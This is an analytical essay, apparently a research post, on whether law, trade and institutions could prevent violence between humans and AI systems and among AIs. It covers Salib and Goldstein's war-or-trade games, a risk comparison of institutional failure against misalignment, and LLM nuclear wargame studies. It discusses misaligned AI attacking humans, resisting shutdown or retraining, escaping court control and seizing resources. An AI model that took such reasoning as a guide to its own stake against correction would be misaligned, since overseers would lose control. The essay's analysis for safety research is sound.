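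With these numbers, the threat of losing its current wealth deters the system only if the chance of getting caught is above 50%. The threat of losing future income can also deter it. If the system expects its future legal income to be worth twice its current wealth, obeying the law is worth 3 times its current wealth and the crime is worth 0.6 × (2 + 2) = 2.4 times. It therefore obeys even though the chance of getting caught is still 40%. The prospect of continued trade can thus make up for some weakness in enforcement.

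### Salib and Goldstein's game

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein model the choice between war and trade as a formal game between humans and AI systems. As in Goldstein's bargaining model, the AI systems are misaligned and have roughly human-level power. Humans could switch off weaker ones.

Under current law an AI system is property. Its developer can delete or retrain it, and often has good reason to. For instance, a system whose goals overlap 40% with the developer's is worth much less to the developer than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. If the system resisted, the police and probably the government would help the developer, so the system has reason to see all of them as enemies. Shutting the system down benefits the developer but exposes everyone to the danger that it fights back.

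Salib and Goldstein give each side two options. An AI attack is any attempt to stop humans from pursuing their goals for good. A human attack includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The alternative is to ignore the other side. In this table the AI's payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

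If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides end up with 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. They assume that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a one-sided attack is worth more than peace. If a one-sided attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace would be possible without any change in the law.

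#### Why punishments and basic protections are not enough

Threatening to punish the AI would add little, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also consider a right not to be deleted or given new goals. Under that right, humans could still make the AI work almost entirely for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. The AI would get 1,500 by obeying rather than 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get 3,500 by exploiting it rather than 3,000 by ignoring it. Neither side would gain by changing its choice, so there would be no war.

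This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to divide with the AI. That isn't enough, because they need to give the AI more than 1,000 to make it obey and have more than 3,000 left for themselves. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep a promise to treat it better, since every improvement comes at their expense. And if humans stopped exploiting the AI out of kindness, it could attack them and get 5,000.

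#### How contracts change the game

A contract not to fight would not reliably prevent war, because the winner could destroy the court meant to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts instead, such as one to design a vaccine in return for computing time.

Even a small sale can be a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides keep their word, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. But if a court makes the cheater pay compensation, so that both get 2, each side does better by keeping its word, whatever the other does.

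One sale worth 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the sides can keep trading, while a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001. The larger game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Contracts would be of little use if anyone could take an AI system's earnings or destroy it. Salib and Goldstein therefore also propose rights to own property and to sue over harm. Companies already have all of these rights. The rights are meant to protect humans, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

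#### Trust still matters

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium in the second table, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The game is now a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating, but only if each trusts the other.

The amount of trust needed depends on how much trade is worth. Let V be the total that each side expects to earn from trade, and q the chance that the other side will trade instead of attacking. Trading is worth qV, while attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trade is therefore the better choice when

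q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If V is 5,001, each side has to be at least 99.9% sure that the other will not attack. If V is 6,000, it has to be more than 50% sure, and if V is 14,000, only 10%. Salib and Goldstein argue that standard theories of how players choose between equilibria favour cooperation here. In one of those theories, players make the choice that is safer when they are unsure what the other will do. They would then choose trade only if V is above 6,000, or 2,000 sales.

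Law could raise q as well as V. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems the rights early, while humans could still easily dominate them. Humans would then sacrifice a valuable opportunity, which would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise. Salib and Goldstein think humans could still turn against AI systems if the rights proved dangerous.

### What the game leaves out

The game gives future trades the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally mean only that peace needs more rounds of trade, which is true if the discount is small enough. But if there is a chance d after each sale that trade ends for good, the expected total value of trade is 3/d. If d is 0.1%, the total is 3,000, so attacking is better however long both sides would like to continue. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%.

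Trade could end because a developer replaces the AI system or because humans have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans could keep selling their work for a long time, even to systems that are better at everything. They compare this to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she gains by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

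An AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines, since people do not need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, so a system short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

In the game, the reward for attacking also stays at 5,000 even as trade makes both sides richer. After 10,000 sales, each side would have earned 30,000, which an attacker might be able to seize. Peace would then last only if the value of future trade grew along with the wealth each side could take.

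Trade could shift power too. An AI system might spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or improving itself until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to AI systems' rights, such as reporting how they use computing power, and base penalties on how much a violation helps a system escape control. They would not give AI systems rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying. They also suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, a loss that would hurt the AI more than humans.

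The evidence from human societies is encouraging but limited. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trade have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. However, Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The evidence also comes entirely from people, who cannot copy themselves or become far more capable within a year, as advanced AIs might.

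### From humans and AIs to AIs among themselves

Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. They suggest this could be realistic because the first AGI might consist of millions of copies with the same goals, and investors might then lose interest in building others. Current competition among AI developers makes a single player seem less likely. If there are several independent AI systems, a game between humans and one AI does not show whether those systems would fight each other.

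Some of the danger would be smaller between two AI systems than between an AI and its human owner, because neither system would have the legal power to delete the other. But each could still fear a first strike, and a company might order its system to attack a competitor's. Contracts between AI systems could help just as contracts with humans could, as long as the systems had something to exchange.

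Very similar systems may have less to trade. If two systems can each write a program for $1 and design a chip for $5, neither gains by specialising. They could still trade if one had spare electricity and the other spare chips, but that trade might end once each had what it needed. Similar systems may misjudge each other less often, but they also have less reason to keep each other alive.

Peace among AI systems could also fail to protect humans. In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed a treaty that divided the lands outside Europe between them. It reduced the risk of war between the two countries but did not protect the people who lived in those lands. AI systems could likewise respect each other's property while agreeing on how to divide what humans own. Humans would be safer if the same courts and rules protected both humans and AI systems, as Hanson proposed.

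#### Who would enforce the contracts

Human courts could enforce contracts between AI systems as long as the systems relied on bank accounts, data centres and power supplies within a government's reach. A court could freeze an account or order a data centre to stop running a system. Enforcement is harder across borders, and no court has power over both the United States and China.

If AI systems became too powerful for human courts, they would have to enforce the law on each other. Suppose one system has 20% of all power and eight others have 10% each. If the largest system breaks a contract, the victim needs two allies to overpower it. Each possible ally may prefer to let the others take the risk, so the largest system may go unpunished even though the rest could easily stop it together. If the largest system has 60%, no alliance can stop it.

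Competing AIs might replace an outside enforcer with a successor they build jointly through a value handshake. Until they could build that successor, they would depend on human courts or alliances.

### When law could hold

To keep the peace, enforcement has to be stronger than any one actor. Signs of this would include the richest AI developers obeying court orders even when they lose a lot by it, and authorities being able to find and shut down every copy of a system that breaks the law. The warning signs would be a single actor with more than half of the available computing power or military strength, or serious AI crimes that usually go undetected.

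Powerful actors also need a lawful way to use their power. AI systems currently have no legal rights, so misaligned systems that became powerful would have little reason to respect the law. Companies and states also need access to legal institutions, because a state that expects a rival's courts or export rules to exclude it permanently has less to lose by breaking them. Forecasters can check whether legal rights keep up with changes in power, and whether institutions are starting to admit new actors before those actors are strong enough to force their admission.

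Finally, each side has to expect more from continued trade than from seizing what the other owns. Wages and prices would give some evidence of this, since they show what AI systems and their owners will pay for human work, and what the systems buy from each other. How long each side expects to keep trading matters as much as current profit. A system that expects its developer to delete it next month has little to gain from years of trade, unless it can keep its earnings or pass them on.

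These conditions can conflict. Property rights give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, but also the money to become stronger than the courts. Limiting that wealth makes enforcement easier but leaves the systems with less to lose. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, it would therefore be most useful to measure whether AI systems are gaining power faster than the institutions that police them.

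## Weighing institutional breakdown against misalignment as a cause

If AI systems outgrow the courts and treaties that restrain them, and people die in the fighting that follows, observers will disagree about whether weak institutions or the systems' goals were to blame. The claim that violence would be "driven more by" one of these means little unless it compares two reductions in risk. The first is how much the risk would fall if institutions held, whatever the AI systems' goals, and the second is how much it would fall if every AI system were intent-aligned, whatever happened to the institutions.

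### A worked comparison

In this comparison, institutions have failed if AI actors can no longer settle disputes without force, or if nobody can enforce the result against the strongest of them. For example, courts that still sit every day have failed if they cannot make a leading AI company obey. AI systems count as misaligned if even one system strong enough to start a serious conflict pursues goals of its own.

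All the figures in the table are invented. Institutions and alignment each have a 30% chance of failing over the decade, and one failure does not change the chance of the other.

| Institutions | AI systems | Chance of this case | Ten-year risk of violent conflict | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Aligned | 49% | 2% | 0.98 points |
| Hold | Misaligned | 21% | 6% | 1.26 points |
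| Fail | Aligned | 21% | 15% | 3.15 points |
| Fail | Misaligned | 9% | 40% | 3.60 points |

The contributions add up to a total risk of about 9.0%. If institutions were certain to hold, the risk would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%. If all AI systems were certain to be aligned, it would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 15% = 5.9%. If both were certain, it would be 2%. Making institutions certain to hold therefore lowers the risk by 5.8 percentage points, and making alignment certain lowers it by 3.1, so with these inputs institutional breakdown is the bigger cause.

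The two reductions add up to 8.9 points, but making both changes removes only 7.0. The difference comes from the case in which everything fails. Sound institutions alone would cut the risk in that case from 40% to 6%, a fall of 34 points, and alignment alone would cut it to 15%, a fall of 25. Those reductions total 59 points, but making both changes would cut the risk by only 38, to 2%. The extra 21 points, multiplied by the 9% chance of this case, account for the 1.9-point difference. Either change would prevent many of the same wars, so it is a mistake to divide the risk into separate shares for institutions and alignment. There would be no overlap if the risks from the two failures simply added together, but the risk in the last row would then be 19% instead of 40%.

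The last row has no effect on which cause comes out ahead, because either change would rule that case out. If m is the chance of misalignment and f the chance of institutional failure, the risk that remains is

2% + 4%·m with sound institutions, and 2% + 13%·f with aligned systems.

The 4 and the 13 are the percentage points that misalignment alone and institutional failure alone add to the 2% baseline risk. Alignment therefore reduces the risk more than sound institutions do only if misalignment is more than 3.25 times as likely as institutional failure. For example, if m is 60% and f is 10%, the total risk is 7.0%, which sound institutions would cut to 4.4% and alignment to 3.3%. Alignment would also reduce the risk more if both chances stayed at 30% but the risk from misaligned systems under working institutions were 20% instead of 6%. Sound institutions would then leave a risk of 7.4%,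 and alignment would leave 5.9%.

The importance of misalignment as a cause depends on the type of conflict. Misaligned AI may add little to the existing danger of war between two states, but misalignment is usually the reason for a fight between an AI system and the people trying to switch it off. A forecaster who ranks the causes of both types of conflict in one table may rank them wrongly for both.

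### Obedient systems and hostile principals

Intent alignment cannot prevent a war that a principal wants. Peace then depends on what the principals stand to gain from fighting, and institutions can change that.

Aligned systems could also start a war that no principal wanted. For this to happen, a system would have to misjudge what its principal wants or lack some skill needed to avoid conflict. It would also have to act without checking with its principal first. It might not check because, in a race to commit to demands, a system that stops to ask may lose to one that does not. Even if consulted, the principal could approve a threat without foreseeing the consequences.

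Clifton suggests a manual for the people who oversee aligned AI, with advice on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to prevent at first. It would only need to help them stop early systems from locking in catastrophic commitments before anyone has thought them through, which doesn't require solving the theory of bargaining. There is good reason to leave some of this research until later, since aligned AI assistants could soon do it much faster than people can, but not the part that would keep those assistants from making such a commitment in the meantime.

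*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) is more pessimistic about aligned systems. It argues that because people want incompatible things, systems that faithfully serve them will pursue incompatible goals, and will act far too quickly for any existing human procedure to settle the disputes. It also argues that no AI system can act as judge, because it lacks the consent of everyone affected, which only democratic procedures can provide.

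The point about speed is stronger than the point about consent. Companies already accept rulings from unelected private arbitrators, and two principals could agree in advance to let an AI system settle routine disputes between them. But such an agreement works only for the people who signed it. Bystanders who might die in the conflict have not consented, and neither has a rival who expects to lose.

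Seth Herd describes a more extreme danger in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*. Herd expects developers to build AGI that follows orders, partly because the people who run AI projects like power and partly because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values. In a fairly slow takeoff, an early AGI would struggle to carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from developing AGI. It might have to sabotage every rival project and then watch for new ones. This effort could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

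If nobody manages the spread of AGI that can improve itself, more and more people will control one. Any of them could order it to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, develop new weapons there and strike. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. It is played only once, because whoever attacks first will probably win. Every AGI in this scenario does what its principal wants, so the conflict would not come from misalignment.

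The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of principals. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering one. The chance of at least one attack in a decade is about 5% with five principals and 63% with a hundred. Herd thinks humanity could survive with a handful of AGIs under a few governments, and notes that the nuclear standoff has lasted so far with only nine participants. But Herd does not expect such a peace to last indefinitely.

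Herd's conclusion depends on attack being easier than defence and on attackers being able to prepare cheaply or in secret. If satellites could find the hidden factories, or if enough of the victim's forces would survive to retaliate, attacking first would no longer be the obvious choice. Herd considers the scenario "frighteningly likely" but not inevitable and invites readers to refute it.

A forecaster who finds the argument convincing would raise the 15% in the table. At 30%, the total risk would be 12.1%. Aligning every system would remove only 1.7 percentage points of that, while sound institutions would remove 8.9. Herd's preferred solution also relies on an institution. Under it, the first groups with AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits to win over other governments.

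### A state that cannot keep up

Institutions could also fail because AI makes them obsolete. Samuel Hammond (not the Hammond of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*) makes this case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He thinks the shape of a government depends on transaction costs, such as the costs of bargaining, watching people and enforcing rules. When technology changes those costs, the old institutions may no longer fit.

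He gives ride-hailing apps as a small-scale example. City authorities used to control taxi services through licences, but the apps made it easy to find a driver and check their reputation. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and much of the control passed from a public commission to private companies.

Cheaper monitoring can also make a state stronger. Hammond cites research showing that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraph lines let politicians supervise distant officials. AI could have the same effect, and he expects some governments to use it to build police states. But constitutional rights limit how closely liberal governments can watch people. If AI made lie detection almost perfect, an American defendant could still refuse the test, but an employer could secretly analyse a worker's face. Companies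 also adopt AI faster than governments. Hammond therefore expects liberal states to weaken relative to the rest of society.

The third part of the Foundation for American Innovation series imagines a future in which alignment is not the problem, because AI systems become easier to control as they grow. The American state still breaks down during the 2030s, as AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts and AI accountants help people avoid tax. By the 2040s, cities check incoming vehicles for contraband and guard against drone swarms, while militias threaten the countryside. In the end, engineers are about to switch on a possibly dangerous superintelligence, and nobody is left to stop them. Hammond argues that an earlier, non-lethal stage of AI development can destroy the institutions that people will need later.

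In this sequence, the two failures in the table would depend on each other. Violence could also come long before the superintelligence, from the militias and from strong states that conquer failed neighbours.

Institutions can still work when government is weaker. Hammond imagines AI judges that read enormous amounts of evidence and give a neutral ruling in an afternoon. If companies accepted those rulings, private courts might keep the peace better than slow public ones. But private courts would have trouble restraining a party that had its own army and did not need anyone's business. Hammond also argues that a patchwork of small competing jurisdictions would be open to conquest by stronger neighbours. Europe's fragmented kingdoms fought for decades before they settled into nation-states.

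His argument is also mainly about order within countries. No government stands above the United States and China, so there is no higher authority for AI to weaken. But AI could weaken each government's control over its own companies, and therefore its ability to keep its promises to the other about AI.

### Misaligned systems as the cause of the breakdown

The table treats institutional failure as independent of what AI systems want, but a misaligned system could cause it. Suppose a government uses copies of one model to audit taxes, defend its computer networks and direct its police. If the model's goals differ from the government's, all three services could fail on the same day. An observer who arrived later would see a failed state and a violent AI system, and might blame the violence on the state's failure rather than on misalignment.

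Some misaligned systems may also have little reason to protect institutions. Barnett's hope that law and trade will keep the peace depends on AI systems gaining something from both. Guive Assadi argues for giving AI systems property rights, and the host of AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) summarizes the argument's starting point as the idea that property rights are a stable way for people to coordinate. A system that owns nothing has no stake in property rights.

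AI systems could undermine the legal system without breaking any laws. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* contrasts the French Revolution, in which people took the nobles' wealth by force, with an imagined alternative in which some nobles make the laws so complex, and the kingdom's finances so full of loopholes, that the others lose everything by due process. If AI systems did this to humans, nobody would need to die at first. But people who had lost everything in court would have no lawful way to recover it, and some might turn to violence.

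*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic. It argues from examples in nature that rivals with conflicting goals overwhelmingly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other, and that there is no reason to expect anything different between humans and AGI. If that is right, the 6% and the 40% in the table are too high. But examples from nature overrepresent coexistence, because we can no longer observe rivalries in which one species drove out the other long ago. Species in a stable balance also usually had many generations to adjust to each other, while an AI system could change greatly within a year.

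In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) question whether institutional breakdown and misalignment are separate causes. They argue that language models learn the full range of human dealings, including friendship, trade, threats and blackmail. In their account, the models cooperate by default because most everyday dealings take place in stable conditions, between people who will meet again. Coercive patterns become more likely when power is very unequal, resources are scarce or somebody threatens to shut the model down. If they are right, whether a system behaves well depends partly on the institutions around it.

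Sornette and colleagues add that AI speeds up human affairs and removes delays that used to give societies time to correct their mistakes. Their argument is theoretical, and a model that copies blackmail in a simulation might not start a war. But the argument gives a reason to think that failing institutions could cause misaligned behaviour, as well as result from it.

The direction matters, even if the two failures occur together equally often in both cases. Suppose both happen in 19.5% of possible futures, each happens alone in 10.5%, and neither happens in 59.5%. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the total risk rises from 9.0% to 11.2% because the worst case is now more common. What would help depends on which failure causes the other:

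- If misalignment breaks institutions, aligning every system also protects the institutions. They would still fail for other reasons 15% of the time, so the risk would fall to just under 4%. Sound institutions would cut it to 3.2%.
- If broken institutions cause misalignment, for example because no regulator stops a reckless race, sound institutions also prevent much of the misalignment. The risk would fall to 2.6%, while alignment alone would cut it only to 5.9%.

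Knowing only how often the failures occurred together is not enough to tell which of these was true. Studies of past violence have much the same problem.

### Violence and the strength of states

All sides in past conflicts were human, so history mainly helps forecasters estimate how much the loss of institutions raises the chance of violence among actors with human motives. In the table, this is the increase from 2% to 15%.

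#### Homicide in Europe

The longest record covers homicide. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines about 390 estimates from before national statistics existed with modern records from ten countries. Homicide rates in Europe fell by a factor of 10 to 50 between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. In the Netherlands, where most of the evidence comes from Amsterdam, the rate fell from about 50 killings a year per 100,000 people to about one.

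Over the same centuries, states grew stronger and took over the punishment of killers. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges considered it an "honorable manslaughter", so he paid a fine to the victim's family and lived a respectable life afterward. By the end of the sixteenth century, such private settlements had become unusual in Germany. The sociologist Norbert Elias thought that people gradually learned to control themselves because the state increasingly monopolized force and economic ties grew closer.

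The details fit this theory less well than the overall trend does. Eisner notes that homicide fell in the Low Countries although they never had a strong central government. Italian cities had a great deal of everyday violence despite employing as many as one police officer for every 145 inhabitants. In New England, a steep fall in homicide between 1630 and 1800 coincided with growing solidarity among the colonists rather than with stronger courts or better policing. Eisner therefore finds that the decline corresponds better with trust in the state than with coercion by it. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (2024) likewise identifies successful nation building as the key to low homicide, with governing institutions as only one part of it.

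For AI, this suggests that the power to punish may not be enough to keep the peace. A court that could shut down any AI system might still fail if the strongest companies and states thought it served their rivals.

But Protestantism, schooling and a stronger sense of individual responsibility also spread in these centuries. Any of them might have made people less violent, and peaceful people are easier to govern. If people's values changed first, the decline in violence is closer to a success of alignment than of institutions. If Elias is right, institutions changed the values, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two caused the decline. Eisner notes that most explanations came after the fact, and *Hard numbers?* challenges the sources behind the homicide rates.

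#### Weak states and civil war

Civil wars are closer to the kind of violence that matters here. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) counted 122 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 and killed at least 1,000 people each. Together they killed at least 16.2 million people, about five times as many as died in battle in wars between states over the same period.

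Ethnic hatred, a common explanation for these wars, did not predict where they broke out once the researchers took income into account. A fairly rich country with many ethnic groups had about a 5% chance of a civil war in the next five years, compared with close to 18% for a fairly poor country with few ethnic groups. The richest fifth of countries had almost no risk, whatever their ethnic make-up.

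Fearon and Laitin attribute this to how rebels fight. A rebel force often has only a few hundred or a few thousand active members, and even a weak government could destroy it if the government knew who the rebels were and where to find them. Rebels therefore survive where the police are weak or corrupt, roads are poor and mountains offer cover. Grievances exist almost everywhere, so they do little to explain why war breaks out in one country and not another.

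This is the best historical support for treating institutional breakdown as the more important cause. If many AI systems, or their principals, have some reason to fight, the number of wars will depend mostly on whether anyone can find and stop those who would start them. But the comparison holds only if hostile goals are as common among AI actors as grievances are among people. If nearly all AI systems are harmless, whether any violence occurs may depend on the rare misaligned one. Like a small rebel group, that system could also hide, by keeping copies of itself on rented computers.

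The study's weak point is that it measures state strength mainly by income per person. Poverty also makes it easier to recruit young men who have few other ways to earn a living. Fearon and Laitin concede that their evidence for the police explanation is not definitive. *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable* argues that researchers often say "state weakness" when they have measured income or population, and that calling a state weak because its police are weak explains very little. War also makes countries poor, and investors may leave before the fighting starts.

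A different way of measuring grievances suggests that they may matter after all. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011) estimated the wealth of ethnic groups from maps of where they live. In very unequal societies, groups much richer or much poorer than the national average fought more often than groups near it. A competition in which a few AI actors quickly become far richer than everyone else would look more like those societies than like a country with ordinary ethnic differences.

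#### When the state disappears

Central authority vanished altogether when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Posen (1993) calls this condition "emerging anarchy" and explains its danger with the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. A group that no authority protects has to protect itself, but its neighbours cannot tell whether its weapons are only for defence. They arm in response, which seems to confirm the group's fears, and the result can be a war that nobody wanted.

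The same could happen between AI companies that no longer trusted any government to protect them. A system that can find weaknesses in its own company's network can usually find them in a rival's too, so each company's defence would look to the other like preparation for an attack, even if both systems were perfectly aligned.

Collapse did not always lead to war, though. Of the 15 states that emerged from the Soviet Union, six had wars on their territory or with a neighbour by the end of 1994: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova, Tajikistan and Russia (in Chechnya). When Yugoslavia broke up, Croatia and Bosnia suffered long wars, Slovenia fought for ten days, and Macedonia seceded peacefully.

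Posen compares Yugoslavia with relations between Russia and Ukraine. Serbs in Croatia remembered the massacres that Croatian fascists had committed during the Second World War, and much of the Yugoslav army sided with Serbia. Russians in Ukraine had no similar reason to fear for their lives, and Soviet nuclear weapons were still there. Both cases involved the loss of a common government, so that loss cannot explain the difference on its own.

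In some cases the violence or the hostile aims came before the collapse. Fearon and Laitin record a new civil war in Somalia after the defeat of its ruler, Siad Barre, in 1991, so an earlier war had already brought down the government. In Yugoslavia, allies of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević had gained four of the eight votes in the federal presidency by 1989, and in May 1991 they blocked the Croatian member from taking his turn as its head. People with conflicting goals took control of part of the institution and stopped it from working, much as misaligned AI systems might, so this was not simply a breakdown that left frightened groups to fight.

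The peace between Russia and Ukraine lasted until 2014. That year, Stanojević returned to Posen's comparison in *Bezbednosna dilema u Ukrajini* to ask which circumstances had changed. Ukraine had given up its nuclear weapons in the 1990s in return for a promise to respect its borders, which Russia also signed. In February 2014 Ukraine's president fled, and Russia seized Crimea while the new government was still weak. Someone who sees institutional breakdown as the main cause can point to the weak government and the unenforced promise. But Ukraine's government had also been weak in 1992, when Russia did not invade, so the aims of Russia's leaders, or their view of what they could get, must have changed as well.

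## Reading the tests of current AI models

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis as often as they like, with AI models in charge of the states, and change one condition at a time. They can't do this with a real crisis, for example to see whether Russia would still have invaded Ukraine in 2014 if the government in Kyiv had been stronger. The models often escalate, and in the best-known recent experiment they used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. But this is weaker evidence about real conflict than it looks, because the rules of a game can make escalation the winning move.

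### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had AI agents run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear strike. In each game, one model ran all eight countries. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios, which opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

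The researchers gave every action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario that opened peacefully, where nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear attack in any scenario, but each played only 30 games, so their results are still consistent with a true rate of nearly one game in ten. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions.

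The score can mislead because it adds up many small provocations. In the scenario that opened peacefully, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without taking any violent actions. Llama-2-Chat averaged only 4.4, although it took about six violent actions per game and occasionally used nuclear weapons. The count of violent actions is therefore more useful than the score for forecasting violence. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They gave the countries goals that sometimes conflicted, and they acknowledge that they did not sufficiently test how the models behave without such goals.

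*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and AI models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same choices as the experts, in 80 games for each version of the set-up. GPT-3.5 statistically matched the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

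The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less aggressive in others. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use an AI weapon for automated targeting. Among teams that had shown restraint in the first of the two moves, 65% of the human teams and 86% of GPT-4o's teams were aggressive in the second. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, which overstates the results.

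The study's main weakness is that one model wrote the dialogue for a whole team. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, and whether the researchers described them as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The study therefore measures a model's prediction of what a committee would do, which may differ from what the model would do if it were in charge.

### Nuclear crises in 2026

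Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. They played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. In each of the games' 329 turns, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne measured how far each side escalated.

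In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight kinds of concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Times it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Times it reached all-out nuclear war |
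|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

(The last two columns count both sides of a model's game against itself, and the wins leave that game out.)

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in one of six attempts and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of its games. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it far more restrained than it was.

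The 95% figure covers every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two higher options that are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes. In one game Claude chose such a threat and reasoned that this meant "staying below actual nuclear use", but Payne's classification would apparently still count it as use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95% as threats of nuclear strikes, whereas Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models routinely use battlefield nuclear weapons.

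Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the program turned both into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the study's totals still attribute these wars to the model. Payne explains this in the text, but readers who see only the totals will think GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose it, in one of the 21 games. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%.

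#### Rules that reward escalation

The rules for winning are a more serious problem. Each turn, the side with the more extreme action gained territory, and the larger the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. A large enough lead ended the game. A side that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory, so it is not surprising that the models made none.

In Payne's game, one side's gain in territory was always the other's loss. Fighting wore down both armies, but neither side lost points for dead civilians or ruined cities. In Fearon's bargaining model, rivals can settle because war destroys things that both could have kept. The two sides in Payne's game therefore had little to bargain over, which makes it a poor test of whether the AI models would accept a settlement that was better for both.

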